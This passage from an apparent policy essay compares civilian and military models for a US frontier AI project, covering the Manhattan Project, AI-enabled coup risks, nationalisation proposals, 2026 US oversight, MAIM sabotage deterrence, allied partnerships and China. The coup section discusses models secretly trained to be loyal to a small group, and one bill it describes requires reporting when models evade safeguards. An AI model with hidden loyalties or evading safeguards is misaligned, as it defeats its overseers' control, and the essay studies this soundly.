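The civilians who took over also used secrecy to protect themselves. During the 1940s, doctors working for the project had injected hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent. In April 1947 an official of the civilian commission told staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The commission also owned Hanford when the site's operators carried out the Green Run in 1949. The civilian control that McMahon's supporters had won did little to open the programme to the people it might harm.

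### Why a single state project could be dangerous

A secret AI project might give its leaders more power over their own country than the atomic bomb did. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the Oxford research group Forethought, compares one Western AGI project with several competing ones. The researchers were unsure whether a single project would slow the international race or protect the model weights better, but they thought it would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, explains how a small group might use that power to take over a state. Together, the two papers support an argument with five premises.

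1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.
2. AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would reduce the need for those people.
3. Whoever runs the project could make its AI loyal to them, either openly or through hidden training that inspectors might miss.
4. If one project had by far the best AI, nobody else would have a comparable system with which to detect or resist a plot.
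5. A state project would put this AI next to the armed forces and intelligence services, under a few people whose work outsiders could not see.

A president, a group of officials or the project's own managers could use the AI to escape the checks imposed by elections, courts and Congress.

Recent history supports the premise that a leader needs other people's cooperation to seize power. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and within about three hours lawmakers had got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon would have been more likely to succeed if his forces had not hesitated.

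AI cannot yet replace everyone a coup needs, since no current system can occupy a parliament. But it can already do some of the work of watching opponents, planning operations and breaking into computers, so the number of willing helpers a plotter needs could fall long before robots replace soldiers.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to address the loyalty problem by training models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and by letting independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. Such a refusal is compatible even with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", because a coup is unlawful. But a leader who attempts a coup usually claims to be acting within the law, as Yoon did, and the model would have to assess whether that was true.

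It is uncertain how long one project could keep the best AI to itself. Merging the companies would remove its domestic competitors at once, but foreign developers might be only months behind. A short monopoly is less dangerous than a long one, though a well-prepared plot might succeed even during a short one.

Aschenbrenner answered the premise about state control by pointing out that constitutional limits on armies have lasted for centuries. American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945 without using them to stay in office. However, nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing a country, because a president cannot use them to read citizens' messages or replace officials who resign in protest. The nuclear record is therefore weak evidence about AI, which can do both.

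Secrecy makes it easier to remove opponents inside a programme. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his role as a government adviser. The case against him relied partly on his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. A civilian-led AI project with the same clearance rules would give its managers the same power over dissenters. Congress could reduce the danger by protecting staff who report abuses to it and by making sure that no single office controls all the most capable models.

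### Company heads and the case for nationalisation

Keeping AI in private companies disperses power less than the argument against a state project may suggest. Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear attack. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that authority, most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. As Gibbons acknowledges, a company head who releases a dangerous model does not kill anyone directly, and any harm depends on what other people do with it. However, voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that even Altman has said he fears too few people could end up controlling AI.

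In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the public should take over AI companies. He treats AI as a question of sovereignty. In his view, a few very rich people control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction, and they are making themselves part of the national security state. He also objects that they are helping to write their own rules. By his account, a bill that Anthropic drafted would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He would use the Defense Production Act to take control of the companies and pay their owners nothing.

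The Act does not allow what Ackerman wants, because it no longer includes a general power to take property, and the Constitution would require compensation anyway. Nationalisation also would not resolve one of his main complaints, AI's ties to the security state, because it would give the companies to a government whose defence and intelligence agencies already want their models. The public would gain control only if Congress also decided who could use the models and for what.

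Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government hold half of each large AI company. Some senior Trump officials have held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of the profits. Adam Thierer, who opposes both ideas, describes them in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and government shareholdings or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation.

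Thierer argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work. If the government owned part of the industry, he says, officials would have to choose which firms, technical methods and uses to support, and would do so for political reasons. He also sees a threat to free speech, since the state would have influence over tools that people use to write and find information. He would address AI's risks through general regulation and share its gains through broad taxes.

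His argument about discovery is strong, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which picked a method people didn't want, is a good example of the problem. The argument does less to answer the worry about power. Competition lets unhappy customers go elsewhere, but it gives no say to people harmed by a model they never bought. General regulation would give them a say, but only if the regulator could inspect the companies and order them to stop.

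A partly state-owned industry might be harder to regulate. The government would earn more when its companies sold more, so its regulators would have a reason to be lenient. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it had to both promote nuclear power and make it safe. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974.

### How the US government oversees AI in 2026

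The US government does not run a single national AI project, so its current arrangements mostly concern the commercial models that agencies buy. Trump signed the main document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It bars suppliers from switching off models that the military relies on, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for using AI lawfully. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum does not require reports of these exceptions to Congress, and it calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

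The White House's national security memorandum on AI forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to comply. The Biden memorandum it replaced came with a framework that listed banned uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum safeguards. EPIC also complains that the new text refers to the privacy and liberties of "American citizens", although many constitutional rights protect non-citizens too. Later rules may fill some of the gaps, but the public will not be able to check any in the classified annex.

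Two former officials assessed the memorandum separately in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, noted that Biden's approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary testing, while Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies. He thought the memorandum settled who controls a deployed model but left open whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress decide what it may lawfully do. He wanted Congress to put the main protections into law. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military technology policy at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change in the text but doubted whether this White House would respect Congress's limits.

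On 2 June Trump had signed a separate order asking developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw both directives as a move towards a more cautious, custodial approach. If that reading is right, the executive branch would act as custodian and learn much more about new models than Congress or the public.

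The Super Intelligence Force continues this pattern. Its name comes from an executive order of 29 September, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use and is described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). That week the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

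Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the task force's leader and three other senior members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary.

| Member | Post | Power that comes with the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, leader | Director of national intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies |
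| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Can bring cases over deception and unfair competition, with the commission's approval |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | Influences which models the military uses |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Oversees federal hiring |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Advises the president, with no separate authority over companies |
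| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Oversees sanctions and reviews of foreign investment |

The group's announced job is to coordinate federal policy, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It must also reconcile a Cabinet that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as fiercely divided over AI. The group has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so its report is due in February 2027. In mid-October, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had adopted its charter. The group then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026).

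A task force of this kind can act quickly, but it gives elected legislators less control than the 1946 settlement did. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Commission's powers into law, the Senate confirmed its members, and a joint committee followed its work. The president created the Super Intelligence Force himself, and he or a successor could abolish it as easily. It resembles the security-only model because an intelligence chief leads it, but it coordinates agencies and private companies rather than running a laboratory.

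*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would set firmer rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights, how they protect those weights, and when a model has evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to report serious security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still correct.

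These reports would go to the Pentagon, so the bill would do more to help the Pentagon oversee its suppliers than to help Congress oversee the Pentagon. Legislators could make it serve both purposes by requiring the Pentagon to pass serious reports to the congressional defence committees.

### Did the bomb make people distrust nuclear power?

Chessen and Martell thought that nuclear power lost public support partly because people associated it with weapons, but the timing suggests this was not the main cause. Americans were acutely afraid of the bomb in the 1950s and early 1960s, when schoolchildren practised hiding under desks and bomb tests spread fallout across the country, yet support for nuclear power was still strong in the mid-1970s. In a 1975 Harris poll, 63 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 19 per cent opposed it. The next year, two-thirds of California's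 voters rejected a measure to restrict them.

Accidents did much more damage to public support for nuclear power. *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994), Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's review of the polls, found that support dropped after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Opponents became a clear majority during the 1980s. Shortly after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, 78 per cent of respondents in an ABC News and *Washington Post* poll opposed building more plants.

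Utilities began to lose interest in nuclear power before the public did. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the original estimates. Growth in demand for electricity also slowed after the 1973 oil embargo. New orders had fallen sharply by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

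Other countries do not fit the weapons explanation well either. Japan, the only country attacked with atomic bombs, had 54 power reactors before the Fukushima accident in 2011. France built both nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest reactor fleets. Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own and closed its last reactors in 2023. The association with weapons may still have made accidents more frightening, because people already associated radiation with the destruction of cities.

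There is better evidence that secrecy reduced public trust in nuclear power. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission finished revising an earlier study of reactor accidents but did not publish the new worst-case estimates, which were more alarming. It released the papers in 1973, when critics threatened to sue, and this gave opponents good reason to doubt its other assurances. The episode supports Chessen and Martell's wider claim about secrecy, although the commission was a civilian body and the study concerned civilian reactors. Distrust also need not last. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy, though the country still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

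### Apollo's popularity, then and later

The Apollo programme, Chessen and Martell's preferred example, was less popular than many people remember. In May 1961, Gallup asked Americans whether they wanted to spend an estimated $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, and 58 per cent said no. *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* (2003), by the historian Roger Launius, collects polls from the rest of the decade, in which between 45 and 60 per cent of Americans usually thought the government was spending too much on space. They tended to put spaceflight near the top of the list of programmes to cut, and preferred to spend the money on problems such as pollution and poverty.

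A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only around the first landing in July 1969, when 53 per cent did. Support grew later, and in a poll for the twentieth anniversary in 1989, about three-quarters said it had been worth it. People who remember Apollo as a project that united the country are probably remembering the landing and its anniversaries.

Launius's findings do not mean that openness failed. The public could see what Apollo cost, many people disliked it, and Congress cut its budget. Apollo survived because the president and enough legislators wanted it, and because most people only had to pay their taxes. A whole-of-society AI programme would need much more from the public, because it would depend on hospitals, schools and small firms using the technology, and they could refuse.

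### What Americans think of AI

Americans view AI less favourably in 2026 than they viewed nuclear power before Three Mile Island. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March, 57 per cent said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones by 46 per cent to 26 per cent. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

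Military secrecy is unlikely to explain much of this. Private companies built these models and sold them openly, and most people know AI through chatbots, office software and news about jobs. Calling a programme civilian would therefore not be enough to win public support. Military control might make opinion worse, but these polls did not test that.

It is also unclear whether Americans would trust the government to do better. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. Yet Quinnipiac found that more Americans were using AI tools than the year before, even as their opinion of the technology fell. People may accept a tool that saves them an hour of work but still object when a hospital or an employer uses AI to make decisions about them, the kind of use the diffusion argument depends on.

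## How rivals and allies respond

Foreign governments have even more reason than American voters to worry about the purpose of a US AI programme. Chessen and Martell warned that an AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project could start a militarised race with China, and argued that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific effort would reduce the risk of conflict. Whether they are right depends on how a rival judges a programme it can only partly observe.

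### The security dilemma

When a state arms itself out of fear, its neighbours cannot be sure that it won't attack them, so they arm too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the standard account of this problem, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. According to Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the resulting spiral can produce competition and even war between states that want only security.

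Jervis thought that how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is worst when attacking is easier and the two kinds of weapon look the same.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

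Experts disagree about the first test. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make existing arsenals obsolete, which would give the attacker an enormous advantage. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could still protect its ability to retaliate with decoys, by moving its weapons unpredictably and by keeping key systems off networks. An attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, so it would be risking its own cities on an untested plan. Fearon's argument seems strong, but Karl Mueller of RAND adds in another essay that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still attack.

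### What a rival can see

Secrecy can alert a rival. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The government restarted uranium research that September, although reports from its spies in Britain probably influenced the decision more than Flyorov's letter. The programme stayed small until August 1945, when Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash effort two weeks after Hiroshima.

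The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had tried to prevent this race. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, but they refused. Telling Stalin would probably not have been enough, since he already knew about the project and would likely have wanted his own bomb anyway.

A rival today could learn different things about an AI programme depending on which model it followed.

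| What the rival wants to know | Secret military programme | Public civilian programme |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute it has | Satellites show the buildings and power supply | Satellites, plus published budgets and permits |
| What methods it uses | Only what spies can learn | Whatever the programme publishes |
| How capable its latest model is | Mostly guesswork | Published tests, and often the model itself |
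| Whether the armed forces will use it | The rival will assume so | The rival cannot rule it out |
| Whether leaders would use it to attack | Satellites cannot show this | Publications cannot show this either |

Openness therefore helps a rival to estimate capabilities much more than intentions, but this could still matter a great deal. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because each side is guessing about the other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow and murky one. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because it makes developers cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right about uncertainty, publishing information about capabilities would help under either military or civilian leadership.

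### Did civilian leadership calm the Moon race?

Apollo was public and civilian, and the Soviet Union still raced against it. In August 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress, the Soviet leadership approved a secret programme to land cosmonauts on the Moon. Its rocket, the N1, failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. Soviet officials did not openly admit the attempt until 1989.

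The Moon race was much less dangerous than the nuclear one, mainly because of what the two sides were building. The Saturn V used fuel so cold that crews had to load it just before launch, and preparing the rocket took weeks. Soviet generals could see that it would have made a very poor missile. The loser also lost only prestige. Whichever agency trains an advanced AI model, rivals can't be confident that it would make a poor weapon or that they would lose only prestige by falling behind.

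Kennedy tried to turn the Moon race into a joint project. He raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, and proposed a joint Moon expedition at the United Nations in September 1963. The Soviet government gave no formal answer. Congress soon barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with another country without congressional consent, and Kennedy died about two months after the proposal. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had at first feared cooperation would show the Americans how few missiles he had, but had been coming round to the idea. This is a family recollection, but the fear was reasonable. A country that is behind may want secrecy more than its rival does, so it won't necessarily respond to a rival's openness by becoming more open itself.

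The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on a joint flight after the space race was over. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to the flight in May 1972, at the summit where the two countries signed their first limits on nuclear arms. An Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in July 1975. To prepare, engineers from both sides had to design a shared docking system, and Soviet officials explained to NASA how three of their cosmonauts had died in 1971. NASA's civilian status made these exchanges easier, since the Air Force could hardly have let Soviet engineers study its missiles. But better relations made the flight possible, and plans for more joint flights lapsed when relations worsened later in the decade.

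Civilian achievements in AI have also alarmed governments. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American commentators used the same phrase in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Neither company was running a military project. Chessen and Martell may be right that a military label would increase the alarm, but a civilian label would not remove its main cause.

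### Would rivals sabotage an AGI project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave a harsher warning about an American Manhattan Project for AGI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be decisive, but concluded that rivals would therefore try to stop anyone who got close to it.

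1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals cannot rely on its promise to use that power peacefully.
3. They would notice the project, because satellites can see data centres of that size.
4. They could disrupt it, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and finally with missiles.
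5. They would accept the risks of doing so in order to avoid being dominated.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hoped that governments could make it stable by agreeing which projects were unacceptable, allowing some inspection and keeping data centres away from cities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja most wanted governments to rule out handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. They expected such automated research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act.

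Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argued that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so China would struggle to decide which advance justified sabotage. An attack on a data centre might fail, or only delay the project while its owners rebuilt. China would also have to fear retaliation, since US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack.

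Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it, and that vague threats can still deter. They noted that no country has shut down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger a military response. Their reply deals well with unclear red lines but less well with retaliation. As Mueller points out, nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and the attacks that are easiest to hide may do the least damage.

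The third step also has weaknesses. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because a new algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's 2025 model surprised senior US officials for this reason. A government that watched only hardware might miss a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Better spying would reduce these errors, but a spy who can judge a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also identifies the need for a level of AI progress that outsiders can both monitor and interrupt in time.

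In an earlier commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mueller and two RAND colleagues doubted that the threat of sabotage would make any state stop its project, because stopping means losing what sabotage would destroy. This overstates the similarity, since a state that stops voluntarily keeps its data centres, can use them for ordinary AI, and avoids a possible war.

The security-only model in particular could make an attack more likely, because strong security that protects model weights from thieves also stops rivals from using spies and covert sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that could not see into a project or quietly slow it down would have to either trust its enemy or bomb the project.

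Mueller concedes that a state cannot both protect its AI as well as possible and leave it vulnerable enough to reassure others. But some protective measures, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace attacks, threaten nobody. Mazarr likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a US strategy around resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

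The sabotage argument would still apply to a project under civilian leadership. All five of its steps concern what the project could produce, and NASA's successor could produce superintelligence just as the Pentagon could. A public programme would mainly reduce false alarms, because rivals would have more evidence of its progress.

### How Britain lost its share of the bomb

An ally can also feel threatened if it helps to build a technology and then loses access to it. In the summer of 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in planning an atomic bomb, and it responded coolly when Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn. Within a year the American project had overtaken the British one, and US officials began to restrict what they told the British.

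Churchill and Roosevelt repaired the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of American, British and Canadian officials oversaw the collaboration. Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

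Very few people in Washington knew about these promises to Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain. Senator McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that Congress would have acted differently if it had seen the agreement. The Manhattan Project's secrecy therefore damaged the alliance as well as protecting the bomb.

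A small group of British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one off Western Australia in October 1952. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. Exclusion from American nuclear work had delayed Britain by some years and made it pay to repeat work its scientists had helped the Americans do, but it had not prevented Britain from getting the bomb.

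The June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign person, including those in allied countries, so a British hospital lost access along with everyone else. A government that expects such orders has a reason to pay for its own models, even if they are worse.

### Two ways to share a project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership that would include the United States, allied democracies and private companies from the start. The partners would first buy chips together and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build larger data centres and gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects, mainly by giving the partnership first claim on the best chips.

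The allies would contribute technology and electricity as well as money. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Canada and France have plentiful electricity. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security, and the US government would probably take the final decisions, though allies could object or leave.

Belfield ranks this partnership above both a private and a purely national project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. The partnership ranks below a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are judgements rather than measurements. The main argument for peacefulness is that an American president could not easily plan a surprise attack through a project that several governments were watching. That is plausible, but China might worry less about surprise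 than about facing a coalition that controls nearly all the best chips. The British case suggests that allies should insist on a public treaty, because a private understanding between leaders may not outlast them.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the host government's safety rules. People and governments around the world, including rivals, could buy shares. In one version, no country could own more than about 20 per cent. The host government would promise not to seize the company, and the company would make seizure harder by putting some of its data centres abroad. A group of countries might also hold keys that could jointly shut down the American data centres if Washington broke its promise.

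The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a Chinese official who owned part of the winning company would have less reason to sabotage it. He also claims that global share ownership would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. He scores the nationalised project at 0.96 and global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. Both scores indicate extreme inequality, and most of the world's poor own no shares.

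Bostrom concedes that shares would not currently persuade China to give up its own projects, because the United States could still refuse to export the best models. Dividends would do little to reassure a government that fears for its survival. His comparison with Intelsat, the satellite network that many countries jointly owned from the 1960s, supports this doubt, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival. Shared ownership would also conflict with the security-only model, because the Pentagon treats foreign ownership as a risk when it clears a company for secret work.

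Neither the partnership nor open investment offers China enough to make it stop competing. The partnership provides stronger security and gives allies a real role, while open investment offers rivals some benefit and could begin with existing companies.

### China's mixture of the two models

China has no single AI project that resembles either Apollo or the Manhattan Project. The Chinese policy most discussed abroad is military-civil fusion, which aims to move technology, people and equipment between civilian and military organisations. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and chaired a commission on it from 2017. The government's 2017 AI plan called for two-way transfers between the armed forces and civilian industry. The aim remains, though officials have used the phrase less in public since about 2020.

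American politicians often describe China's military-civil fusion policy as if every Chinese company worked for the army. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that it was partly an attempt to fix a weakness, because China's military and civilian industries had long worked separately. There are signs that they now work together more. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military and found many newer private firms among the winners, alongside traditional state-owned suppliers.

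The other main policy, AI Plus, is about diffusion. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, told officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It wanted adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Far more of the document is about using AI than about reaching AGI first. Chinese companies have also released many of their best models for anyone to download. On this evidence, Chinese policy is closer to Ding's theory of national power than the US Commission's 2024 proposal was.

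China uses secrecy where it depends most on foreign technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, with some staff working under false names. People involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The prototype had not yet produced working chips.

China therefore resembles the whole-of-society model in how widely it tries to spread AI, and the security-only model in its work on chipmaking machines. But it lacks the public control that the American version of the whole-of-society model assumes. Chinese voters cannot cut the budget, and a Chinese AI company could not realistically sue the defence ministry as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

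A shortage of chips may explain part of this approach. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total capacity and China about 15 per cent. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. This gives China good reason to concentrate on applications, and it might put more into a race for AGI if it had enough chips.

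The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

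These contacts did not depend on a civilian American programme. An intelligence chief was leading Trump's AI task force by November, and generals and spies had also shaped policy when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. The incident channel may be more useful than the general promises, because it would let one government ask about a suspicious training run or cyberattack before deciding it was under threat.

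## Programmes that mix the two: Operation Warp Speed and the Genesis Mission

The United States has mixed the two models too. In 2020 its health department and the Pentagon jointly ran Operation Warp Speed, a crash programme to produce a Covid-19 vaccine. Since November 2025 the Department of Energy, a civilian department that also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has led the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in science. These programmes offer some evidence on whether a government could have civilians run some parts of a frontier AI effort and the military run others.

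### How Operation Warp Speed divided the work

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The health and defence secretaries jointly oversaw the programme. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), was the chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, an Army logistics specialist, was the chief operating officer.

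Each department mostly did what it already knew how to do. The health department's agencies paid for much of the development and helped run the trials, and its scientists had helped design one of the vaccines. The Pentagon negotiated many of the contracts and planned deliveries, while the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory extensions. The companies owned and made the vaccines. In September 2020 the health news site STAT obtained an organisation chart showing that only 29 of about 90 leaders worked outside the Pentagon. The military therefore supplied most of the managers, but Slaoui and the health agencies led the scientific work.

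Operation Warp Speed backed three kinds of vaccine, with two candidates of each. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the coronavirus. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a different, modified virus, and protein vaccines contain the piece itself.

| Companies | Type | First large US order | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
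| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.5 billion for 100 million doses | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1 billion for 100 million doses | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion for 100 million doses | July 2022 |
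| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion for 100 million doses | Never |

Before 2020 no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for general use, while protein vaccines had been common for decades. Judging by these dates, a programme using only the familiar method would have waited until July 2022 for a vaccine. Backing several methods at once helped here for the same reason it helped the Manhattan Project.

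The programme also saved time by running steps in parallel. According to the Government Accountability Office's review *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), companies overlapped some phases of their human trials with one another and with animal studies. A company would normally wait for good results before paying for large-scale production. The government paid most of these companies to start early so that successful vaccines would be ready sooner, at the risk of losing money on failed ones. It also used the Defense Production Act to get them scarce supplies, and helped foreign technicians get visas to install equipment, which would have been awkward for a security-only programme.

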